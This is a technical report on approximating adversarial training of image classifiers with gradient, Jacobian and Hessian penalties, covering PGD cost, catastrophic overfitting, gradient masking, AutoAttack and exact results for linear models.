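# Approximating adversarial training with gradient, Jacobian and Hessian penalties

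## Adversarial training and why it is expensive

Adversarial training helps a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. At every training step, an algorithm searches for the small alteration that most increases the model's loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. The model then trains on the altered input. This works better than almost anything else researchers have tried, but the search makes training take several times as much computation.

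Some methods reduce computation by leaving out all or most of the search. They measure how steeply the loss rises around the unaltered input, and in some cases how quickly that slope changes, and add the measurement to the training loss as a penalty. The gradient and the Jacobian contain the first derivatives, which describe the slope, while the Hessian contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. Judging whether such a penalty is a good substitute requires knowing what the search does, how much computation it takes, and how a model can look robust without being so.

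### Adversarial examples and budgets

Image 126 in the CIFAR-10 test set shows a deer. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, with three colour values for each of its 32 by 32 pixels. If an attacker can change each number by at most 8, a person will normally still see a deer, but a network with ordinary training will almost certainly misclassify the image. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, includes an ordinary network for comparison. It labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, and 0.0% after an attack of this size.

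An altered input that makes the model fail in this way is an adversarial example, and the original input from the dataset is the clean input. The limit on the size of the alteration is the budget, written ε, and that size is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the size of its largest entry, so the limit for the deer is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 when colour values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker could use all of that budget to move one colour value halfway across its range, or spread it evenly over the image, changing each value by only about 2.3/255.

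### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on clean inputs small. Adversarial training asks for a small loss at the worst point within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right]$$

Here x is a clean input, y its correct label, δ the change to the input and ℓ the loss, and the expectation is an average over the training data. Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training this form in 2017. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that the inner maximisation, the search for the worst δ, is NP-hard to solve exactly. In practice, researchers settle for a good δ found by gradient-based search.

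### Gradient, Jacobian and Hessian of a two-pixel model

The search runs on derivatives, and so do the penalties that replace it. It helps to see them once at a size where one can write them out. Take a model with two pixels and two classes, whose logits (the raw class scores, before the model turns them into probabilities) are

$$z_1 = 2x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_2 = -x_1 + x_2.$$

Let the clean input be x = (0.6, 0.4), with class 1 correct. The logits are then 0.8 and −0.2. The prediction depends only on their difference, the margin m = 3x₁ − 2x₂, which equals 1 here. The model gives class 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) = 0.731. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of that probability, here 0.313.

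The Jacobian holds the first derivatives of all the outputs, with one row per logit and one column per pixel. The input gradient holds the first derivatives of the loss alone:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla_x \ell = (-0.807,\ 0.538).$$

So the loss rises if pixel 1 gets darker or pixel 2 gets brighter. The Hessian holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels (not the weights, which is what the word means in much of the optimisation literature):

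$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1.77 & -1.18 \\ -1.18 & 0.79 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian's eigenvalues measure curvature, which is how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves. The eigenvalue is 2.56 along (3, −2), the direction in which the margin changes fastest, and 0 along (2, 3), where the margin does not change. Because the logits of this toy model are linear, its Jacobian is the same at every input and all the curvature comes from the cross-entropy loss. In a deep network, the logits are nonlinear as well. For the deer image, the input gradient has 3,072 entries, the Jacobian 30,720 and the Hessian more than nine million, so writing out the full Hessian during training is impractical.

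### One step of PGD, and the bill

The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss here. For an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(x+\delta, y;\theta))\big),$$

where α is the step size and the projection clips every entry of δ back into the range from −ε to ε. Take the two-pixel model with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, and start from δ = 0 (in practice the search starts from a random point within the budget). A forward pass through the model gives the loss, and a backward pass gives its gradient, whose signs are (−1, +1). The step moves δ to (−0.05, 0.05), and the loss goes from 0.313 to 0.387. A second step reaches (−0.1, 0.1), where the loss is 0.474. A third would overshoot the budget, and the projection would put δ back where it was. The model still picks class 1 at that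 point, though with less confidence, and an attacker would need a budget above 0.2 to change its answer. Incidentally, the gradient at the clean input predicts a rise of 0.134 over the two steps and the true rise is 0.161. Most of the gap comes from curvature.

Ordinary training takes two passes per update, one forward and one backward. PGD-k training first runs k PGD steps to find an adversarial input, and each step takes a forward and a backward pass. The model then trains on that input, which takes the usual two passes, so each update takes 2 + 2k passes. With ten steps, that is 22 passes, eleven times as many as ordinary training.

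That ratio somewhat overstates the extra computation, because the passes are not equally heavy. A backward pass that updates the weights takes about as much computation as two forward passes, while one that only computes the gradient for the image takes about as much as one. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts computation this way for ten-step TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training whose loss compares the model's outputs on the clean and the attacked image. The ten steps take the equivalent of 20 forward passes. One more forward pass supplies the clean outputs that the attack needs, and computing and differentiating the final loss takes another six. The total is 27, against 3 for ordinary training, a factor of nine. By the same count, plain PGD-10 takes 23, a factor of nearly eight. The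 simpler count of 2 + 2k is good enough for comparing methods, though it makes those that need less computation look slightly better than they are.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) sorts attempts to reduce the compute required into three groups. Some reuse computation, for instance by letting the attack and the weight update share a backward pass. Others cut the number of steps, usually to one, and then correct the problems this causes. The rest drop most or all of the search and penalise the local shape of the loss. The case for penalties depends largely on the problems caused by cutting steps.

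### Catastrophic overfitting

Qin and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255, then attacked each version with a strong search that targets every wrong class in turn. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly under this attack.

| PGD steps in training | Passes per update | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
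|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 6 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 10 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 18 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 34 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

Cutting the number of steps from sixteen to four barely lowers robustness, but a further cut to two eliminates it, and the loss is hardly visible in the clean accuracy.

Researchers call this kind of collapse catastrophic overfitting, mostly when discussing the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step the size of the whole budget. Training lowers the loss at the one point that the step reaches. It can do this by making the model robust, or by bending the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean input no longer points towards the harmful changes. In the second case, the single-step attack fails and the training loss stays low, but an attack with more, smaller steps still succeeds.

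The risk of collapse depends a good deal on the budget. In the experiments of *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), FGSM training on CIFAR-10 gave 74.72% robust accuracy at 2/255 but 0.00% at 12/255, where clean accuracy was still 80.23%. Starting the step from a random point did not help at 12/255, while a version with stronger noise kept 30.17%. At 8/255, though, single-step training with a random start can work. RobustBench lists such a model at 43.21%, less than a point below the 44.04% of Madry and colleagues' original multi-step model, and on a smaller network. Single-step training, at around 4 passes per update, is therefore a real competitor to the penalties, though a fragile one.

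### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting can lead to gradient masking (or gradient obfuscation), in which a model's gradients mislead attacks although adversarial examples still exist. Qin and colleagues plotted the loss around an image of a deer and found a jagged surface for a network trained with one PGD step, but a much smoother one for a network trained with eight. On a jagged surface, the slope at one point says little about the loss a short distance away, so a search with few steps can miss adversarial examples.

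A very flat loss can also hide a model's weakness from PGD. Multiplying both logits of the two-pixel model by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, so an attacker still needs only a budget above 0.2 to change the answer for the clean input. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss now contains a factor of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. PGD started from the clean input takes the sign of zero and doesn't move, so the model would pass this test despite being no more robust than before.

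Johnson and Rim recall a survey of the defences presented at a single conference, most of which relied on obfuscated gradients and failed once attackers knew this. This is a greater concern for the methods in this report than for most, because a penalty on the gradient at the clean input favours a function that is flat at the point where many attacks begin. A small gradient there may mean that the model is robust in the whole neighbourhood, or only that the function is flat at that point and steep next to it.

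### AutoAttack

The standard safeguard is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein put together in 2020. It needs no tuning for the model under test. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself as the search goes on.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This takes the gap between the correct logit and the best wrong one, and divides it by the gap between the largest and the third-largest logit.
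- FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, and then checks whether it fits the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

The attacks use different losses because of cases like the model above, whose logits are scaled up a thousandfold. Such scaling can eliminate the cross-entropy gradient and stall the first attack. The second attack still works because its loss is a ratio in which the scaling factor cancels, though the ratio needs at least three classes. Square Attack covers the case where gradients are useless for any loss. The choice of loss also matters in less contrived settings. Qin and colleagues found that attacks on the difference between logits reduced accuracy more than attacks on the cross-entropy.

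*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack set of attacks on more than fifty published models, the original robustness figures were often over ten percentage points too high. Even a test with many PGD steps can overestimate robustness. One of the improved single-step models in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31% against fifty PGD steps but 42.43% against AutoAttack.

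AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. Any attack gives only an upper bound on true robustness, since a stronger attack may exist, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks designed for a particular model. The robust accuracy of one defence on its CIFAR-10 list falls from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when an attack that transfers adversarial examples from a related model is added. A good AutoAttack score is still strong evidence that a new penalty improves robustness, while a good score under PGD alone is fairly weak evidence.

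### How robust the best models are now

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the largest model from Bartoldson and colleagues tops the RobustBench leaderboard, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an adaptive attack. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy, but its model is not on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones.

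ImageNet is harder, with 1,000 classes and much larger photographs, and the usual budget is 4/255. The best AutoAttack accuracy Bunzel lists from RobustBench is 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy. This result also comes from a MeanSparse model, so it may be slightly too high. Work outside the leaderboard has reported higher robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points with a very large model and a web-scale dataset. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached 71.54% under AutoAttack, which is comparable with 62.12% only if it used the same 4/255 budget.

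These models are less accurate on ordinary images than standard networks of the same or a similar design. Bunzel finds an average loss of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. Training them also takes more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best model for CIFAR-10, whose own training set has 50,000 images.

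Bartoldson's team estimates that humans would classify about 90% of the attacked CIFAR-10 test set correctly, so 100% is not a sensible target. Three team members looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong, and often got them wrong too, because the attack had blurred the object away or drawn in another one. Three people are a small sample, but the curves that the team fitted to its training runs level off at about the same accuracy. Reaching that accuracy with present methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. The team concludes that progress will have to come from better architectures and from training algorithms that need less compute.

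## From worst-case loss to a penalty on derivatives

The inner maximisation is hard because the loss of a deep network is a complicated function of its input. Close to a clean input, though, a Taylor expansion approximates the loss with a much simpler function. In some cases there is a formula for the largest value of this simpler function within the budget, and that formula serves as the penalty.

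### The first-order penalty

Write g for the input gradient at the clean input x. For a small change δ,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g\cdot\delta.$$

The attacker can influence only the second term. With an ℓ∞ budget, each entry of δ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so the best choice moves every entry the full distance in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\|g\|_1.$$

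This is the FGSM step, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived in the same way. With an ℓ2 budget, the entries share one limited length, and it pays to spend more of it on pixels with larger derivatives. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best δ points exactly along the gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\|g\|_2.$$

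Both results are cases of Hölder's inequality, by which g·δ is at most ‖g‖_q‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. Some δ always reaches that limit, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big[\ell(x)+g\cdot\delta\big] = \ell(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_q.$$

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm, which means that the q-norm of g is the largest value that a linear function with coefficients g takes on the p-norm unit ball. An ℓ∞ attack therefore leads to a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and an ℓ2 attack to a penalty on its ℓ2 norm. In the two-pixel model, where g = (−0.807, 0.538), an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 gives a predicted rise in loss of 0.097, with δ = (−0.083, 0.055). An ℓ∞ budget of the same size gives a predicted rise of 0.134.

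Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, contrast this with random noise, where the effects of different pixel changes on the loss mostly cancel. If all 3,072 entries of the deer's gradient have the same size, moving each colour value up or down by ε at random typically changes the loss √3,072 (about 55) times less than the attack does.

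Averaging ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖_q over the training data gives an objective that doesn't require a search for the worst-case perturbation. Computing it requires one input gradient per image. Training must then differentiate the norm of that gradient with respect to the weights, which needs a second backward pass and is called double backpropagation.

For small budgets, this is nearly the same as single-step adversarial training. Goodfellow's team trained on the average of the clean loss and the loss after an FGSM step. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues substitute the first-order expansion into that average and get

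$$\tfrac12\big[\ell(x)+\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_1\big] = \ell(x)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|g\|_1,$$

which is the gradient penalty with a weight of ε/2. At larger budgets the methods differ. FGSM training computes the loss at the attacked image itself, so it includes whatever the higher derivatives contribute there. The penalty only extrapolates from the clean image.

### Adding the second-order term

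Taking the expansion one term further gives

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The new term corrects for the change in slope between the original input and the perturbed one. In the two-pixel model with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, it raises the predicted increase in loss from 0.134 to 0.159, close to the true increase of 0.161.

Maximising this expression is harder, because the gradient and the Hessian may favour different directions. García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the regularized risk of distributionally robust learning over deep neural networks*, suggest two simple penalties for ℓ2 budgets. If the gradient is large compared with ε, the best δ still points roughly along it, and the extra term is

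$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{g^\top H g}{\|g\|_2^2},$$

half the squared budget times the curvature in the gradient direction. If the gradient is negligible, the best δ follows the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, and the penalty is ε²/2 times that eigenvalue. They count the eigenvalue only when it is positive, since an attacker can't use negative curvature to raise the loss.

Between these extremes, the ℓ2 problem still has an exact solution. Optimisation researchers call it the trust-region subproblem, and it turns up inside many general-purpose optimisers. Salahi, Taati and Wolkowicz (2015), in *Local Nonglobal Minima for Solving Large Scale Extended Trust Region Subproblems*, state the conditions for a minimum. With the signs reversed for a maximum, δ is a best attack on the quadratic exactly when some number λ ≥ 0 satisfies all of the following:

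- (λI − H)δ = g, so that the slope of the quadratic at δ is λδ and points straight out of the ball (or is zero).
- λ is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of H.
- δ is within the budget, and either uses all of it or has λ = 0.

It is surprising that these conditions are sufficient, because H can have eigenvalues of both signs and the quadratic can then have a second, lower peak on the edge of the ball. When λ is strictly larger than every eigenvalue of H, the solution is

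$$\delta = (\lambda I-H)^{-1}g, \qquad \|\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_i \frac{(u_i\cdot g)^2}{(\lambda-\mu_i)^2},$$

where μᵢ and uᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H. The length of δ shrinks steadily as λ grows, so finding the λ that gives length ε is a one-dimensional search. If the quadratic has a peak inside the ball, λ is zero and δ is that peak. Compared with the plain gradient step, the formula tilts δ towards directions of high curvature, where λ − μᵢ is small. The two-pixel model needs no tilt because its gradient already lies along the top eigenvector. With a budget of 0.1, λ is 12.25 and δ is the same as before.

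The formula can fail when the gradient has no component along the top eigenvector, which the literature calls the hard case. *Implicit regularity and linear convergence rates for the generalized trust-region subproblem* (2021) has a two-dimensional example, which for a maximum reads

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad g=(-3,\,0), \qquad \varepsilon=1.$$

Here the formula still works, with λ = 2 and δ = (−1, 0), because the gradient is strong enough to use up the budget. With a weaker gradient of (−1, 0), the gradient gives a step of only 0.5, even at λ = 1, the smallest value allowed. The best attack uses the rest of the budget along the second axis, in either direction, and reaches (−0.5, ±0.87). The quadratic rises by 0.75 there, compared with at most 0.5 along the gradient alone. So when the gradient is small, the worst change may lie mostly in a direction that the first-order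 penalty does not account for.

For a photograph, H is too large to compute all its eigenvectors. Methods that attempt this problem during training therefore approximate the solution iteratively, using products of H with single vectors.

### Why the ℓ∞ version is NP-hard

Most image benchmarks use ℓ∞ budgets, for which the quadratic problem has no comparable solution. A graph problem shows why. Suppose each pixel is a node of a graph, the gradient is zero, and H is chosen so that δᵀHδ is the sum of (δᵢ − δⱼ)² over all edges. This function is convex, so it reaches its maximum over the box of allowed changes at a corner, where every entry of δ is ε or −ε. An edge adds 4ε² if its ends have opposite signs and nothing otherwise. The best corner therefore divides the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

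That is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so a fast method for every ℓ∞ quadratic would also solve max-cut quickly. Trying every corner is infeasible for an image like the deer, because the number of corners has 925 digits. For ℓ∞ budgets, replacing the loss with its second-order expansion therefore doesn't by itself remove the hardness of the original search.

Enlarging the box to the smallest ℓ2 ball that contains it, with radius ε√d for d pixel values, makes the problem solvable again. The maximum over the ball is always at least as large as the maximum over the box. For a triangle graph, the maximum of ½δᵀHδ is 4ε² over the box and 4.5ε² over the ball. With 3,072 values the ball is much too large, since it lets an attacker change a single value by 55 times the budget. SOAR, one of the methods described later, relies on this relaxation.

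### What a true upper bound needs

None of the formulas so far guarantees anything about the real loss. Two smooth functions can have the same value, gradient and Hessian at x and differ by any amount a short distance away. Taylor's theorem shows what is missing. For a twice-differentiable loss and any δ, there is a point z somewhere between x and x + δ at which

$$\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H(z)\,\delta$$

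holds exactly. The Hessian here belongs to z, not to x. Let L be the largest eigenvalue that the Hessian has anywhere within the budget, or zero if all of them are negative. Then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\ \le\ \ell(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_q+\tfrac12 L r^2,$$

where r is the greatest Euclidean length that the budget allows, ε for ℓ2 and ε√d for ℓ∞.

In the two-pixel model, the top eigenvalue is 2.56 at the clean input and 3.06 at the corner that PGD reached. The larger value gives an upper bound of 0.165 on the rise, slightly above the true rise of 0.161. The estimate from the clean Hessian alone, 0.159, was slightly too low. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, r² is about 3, so the bound adds roughly 1.5L to the loss. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so the bound is of little use unless L is below about 1 throughout the box.

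García Trillos and García Trillos prove that the first-order training objective differs from the true worst-case objective by at most a constant times ε², with the same constant for all weights. A minimiser of one is therefore nearly a minimiser of the other. Their analysis also covers an attacker who spreads a shared budget over the dataset. If the budget limits the root-mean-square size of the changes, the penalty is the root-mean-square of the gradient norms.

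The theorem assumes that second derivatives stay below one fixed limit at all inputs and for all weights that training could reach. Networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a, have kinks where no second derivative exists. Smooth networks can also violate this assumption if their weights can grow without limit. For instance, multiplying the two-pixel model's logits by k multiplies its peak curvature by k².

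Qin and colleagues give a bound that needs no second derivatives. They define γ(ε, x) as the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the loss and its linear approximation, and show that

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| \le |g\cdot\delta| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

This holds for any differentiable loss, but finding γ itself requires maximising over all allowed changes. A few gradient steps may underestimate γ, which would make the right-hand side an estimate rather than a bound.

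If the loss is convex in the input, the first-order approximation ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖_q is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the tangent plane of a convex function never rises above the function. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so this applies to every linear classifier. It doesn't apply to deep networks in general.

### Logistic regression, where the exact answer is known

For a linear model, one can calculate the worst-case loss and compare the penalties with it. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) show in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that for any convex loss of a linear score w·x, the worst case is at one of the two ends of the range of scores the attacker can reach, w·x ± ε‖w‖, where ε is the attack budget and ‖w‖ is the dual norm of w. In a two-class problem with labels y = ±1, the margin is m = y(w·x + b), where b is a constant offset.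 If the loss falls as the margin rises, the best attack always lowers the margin by s = ε‖w‖.

Logistic regression is the two-class linear model with cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the two-pixel model is an example. For an ℓ∞ budget s is ε‖w‖₁, and the exact worst-case loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,s-m}\big).$$

With π = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for the probability of the correct class, the first-order value is

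$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + s(1-\pi),$$

and the second-order value adds ½s²π(1 − π).

| Margin m | Reduction s | Exact worst-case loss | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3.049 | 3.008 | 3.060 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.313 | 1.193 | 1.318 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.246 | 0.299 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.693 | 0.017 | 0.062 |

The first-order value is always too low because the loss is convex. The second-order value can be too high or too low, though it is fairly accurate in the first three rows. Both are very inaccurate in the last row, where the model gives the correct class a probability of 99.75% on the clean input and the attacker can reduce this to 50%. They fail because the first derivative contains the factor 1 − π and the second contains π(1 − π), both of which are about 0.0025. When a model is confident in the correct class, the derivatives of its loss are close to zero even if an attack can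 change its prediction.

Training can therefore lower the first-order loss without making the model more robust. In the two-pixel model, a budget of 0.4 is twice what an attacker needs to change the model's prediction, and gives m = 1 and s = 2. The exact worst-case loss is 1.313 and the first-order value is 0.851. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the exact loss to 10.0 but lowers the first-order value to 0.001. Exact adversarial training on this example would shrink the weights towards zero, where the loss is 0.693, whereas training on the first-order objective could reach a lower value by making them very large. The second-order term doesn't prevent this, because it also vanishes as the weights grow. Penalising the derivatives of the logits avoids this particular failure, because those derivatives don't shrink as the model becomes more confident.

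The exact loss also becomes insensitive to the attack when the model is confident, but only once the margin m is well above s. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this is because the term ε‖w‖₁ is inside the logarithm, where it reduces the margin. Adding ε‖w‖₁ to the training loss instead, as in ℓ1 weight decay, gives a penalty that never fades, however large the margin. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) points out that the two treatments agree on examples the model gets badly wrong, because log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) is almost a straight line there. The first row of the table is such a case. In Goodfellow's experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training of a neural network worked well with ε = 0.25, but ℓ1 weight decay on the first layer was already too strong with a coefficient of 0.0025 and left the network with an error above 5% on its training set.

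### Linear models for which a penalty is exact

Whether a penalty reproduces adversarial training exactly depends on the loss. For regression with the absolute error |r|, where r is the difference between the target and the prediction, the worst-case loss is |r| + ε‖w‖, again with the dual norm. The attack adds the same amount to the loss on every example, so a fixed penalty on the weights is exact. The gradient penalty has the same value wherever r is not zero.

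With squared error the worst case is

$$\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|\big)^2 = r^2+2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|+\varepsilon^2\|w\|^2.$$

The first two terms give the first-order value, which is ε²‖w‖² below the worst-case loss. The second-order value is exact because the loss is quadratic. Neither adds a fixed penalty on the weights, since the middle term depends on the size of each error. Ribeiro and colleagues find conditions that remove this dependence. If all targets are positive, the features have mean zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target, then every error is positive and the average error equals the average target whatever the weights are. The worst-case loss is then mean squared error plus a function of ‖w‖ alone. For ℓ∞ budgets, minimizing this loss gives the same solution as the Lasso, which adds a multiple of the ℓ1 norm to the squared error. For ℓ2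 budgets, it matches ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared ℓ2 norm.

On data from 442 diabetes patients, ℓ∞ adversarial training and the Lasso gave nearly the same coefficients over a range of budgets and penalty strengths. The two methods differ more when there are more features than examples. Adversarial training then fits the training data perfectly at every budget below a certain threshold, while the Lasso and ridge regression do so only as the penalty strength goes to zero.

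For classification with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves that robust training is exactly equivalent to adding c‖w‖ to the total loss when no linear classifier separates the two classes. The attacker's budget is of a different kind here, a total c to divide among all the training examples. Because the classes can't be separated, every choice of weights misclassifies at least one example, and the loss on that example rises one-for-one as its margin falls. Using the whole budget on that example adds c‖w‖ to the total loss. No other way of dividing the budget adds more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls. The resulting objective is close to the standard support vector machine objective.

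The equivalence does not hold in adversarial training, where every example has its own perturbation budget. The worst-case loss for each example is then max(0, 1 − m + s). Examples with a margin m above 1 + s contribute nothing, so a fixed penalty overestimates the increase in loss. The penalty can still be a useful guide. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) derives upper and lower bounds on an adversarial training objective for linear classifiers, and concludes that the objective essentially penalises the dual norm of the weights.

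With three or more classes, even a linear model generally has no such formula. Each wrong class has its own most damaging direction, and usually no single δ points in all of them. Assuming that the attacker can change each class's score independently would again overstate the damage.

### The two sources of curvature in a network

A deep network's loss is the cross-entropy of its logits, and the logits are themselves functions of the input. Differentiating twice with the chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

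$$H = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top\big)J \;+\; \sum_k (\pi_k-y_k)\,\nabla_x^2 z_k.$$

π is now the vector of class probabilities, J is the Jacobian of the logits, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term, called the Gauss-Newton part, contains the curvature of the cross-entropy. It uses only first derivatives of the network and never has negative eigenvalues. The second term contains the curvature of the logits. The two-pixel model has linear logits, so this term is zero and the Gauss-Newton part is the whole Hessian.

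*Reducing Adversarial Training Cost with Gradient Approximation* (Gong, 2023) uses the outer product of the loss gradient with itself, ggᵀ, as a rough stand-in for H. This takes less compute, but ggᵀ only resembles the Gauss-Newton part. For two classes, it is smaller by a factor of eᵐ, where m is the margin. The factor is 2.7 for the two-pixel model and about 400 at a margin of 6, so ggᵀ misses most of the curvature where the model is confident.

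Gong still found that, by the end of adversarial training, an expansion with this substitute predicted the loss at the points PGD found to within 0.001 for two CIFAR-10 networks. Since the substitute can be so far from the true Hessian, the small error suggests that curvature contributed little at those points. That is plausible for networks whose loss adversarial training has already flattened, but the result is weak evidence about networks trained in other ways.

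In a ReLU network, the second part of the Hessian is zero at almost every input because the network is piecewise linear. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the logits are linear functions of the pixels. That leaves only the Gauss-Newton part, which has rank at most nine when there are ten classes. At a typical point, the loss therefore curves in at most nine of the deer image's 3,072 independent directions.

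This doesn't mean that the logits stay linear over the whole budget, because the slope can jump wherever a ReLU switches. Consider a model with one pixel and the margin

$$m(x) = 1-100\max(0,\,x-0.01).$$

At the clean input x = 0, the margin is 1 and all its derivatives are zero, so both expansions predict that perturbing the input leaves the margin unchanged. At x = 8/255, however, the margin is −1.14 and the classification is wrong.

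Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, note that the zero Hessian of the logits describes only a very small region around the input, so they measure curvature over a longer distance. They compute the loss gradient at x and at x + hz, for some direction z, and divide the difference by the step h. This approaches the product Hz as h shrinks to zero, but they deliberately keep h finite. In the one-pixel model, the slope doesn't change over a step of 0.005, but it changes a lot over a step of 0.02, which crosses the kink. Another option is to replace ReLU with a smooth activation function, which spreads each kink over a range of inputs, so that the derivatives at the clean input can carry some information about it.

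## Early penalties on the input gradient, 1992 to 2019

Two researchers proposed the penalty on the input gradient in the early 1990s, before the study of adversarial examples began, to help networks generalise. From 2015 several groups, often independently, used it as a defence against those examples. These methods are now mainly of historical interest, though the later penalties developed from them. All their robustness figures predate AutoAttack, so some are probably too high.

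### Double backpropagation

Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, started from the idea that a small change to an input should not change a network's outputs. A year before, in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), they had reported that the method helped a network read characters it had not seen in training. They added a term to the training loss that grows with the derivatives at each training input. With the cross-entropy loss that later researchers used, the objective is

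$$\ell(x)+\lambda\|g\|_2^2,$$

where g is the input gradient and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a linear model, ordinary weight decay does much the same thing, because the weights are the derivatives. In a deep network, small weights don't guarantee small derivatives, or the other way round.

Differentiating this penalty with respect to the weights takes four passes:

1. A forward pass computes the logits and the loss.
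2. A backward pass runs from the loss to the input and gives g, from which the penalty follows.
3. A third pass differentiates the penalty through the calculation of step 2. It starts at the input and ends at the output.
4. A fourth pass continues from the output back through the calculation of step 1.

Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, treats the first two of double backpropagation's four passes as one network of twice the depth. The last two passes are then ordinary backpropagation through that network. He counts how often the algorithm applies a layer's weights, because this operation takes most of the computing time. For a ten-layer network the count is 39, compared with 19 for ordinary training.

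The fourth pass is necessary because the weights affect g in two ways. Take a model with one pixel x, one weight w and the margin m = wx. If π is the probability of the correct class, the input gradient is g = −w(1 − π), and

$$\frac{dg}{dw} = -(1-\pi) + m\,\pi(1-\pi).$$

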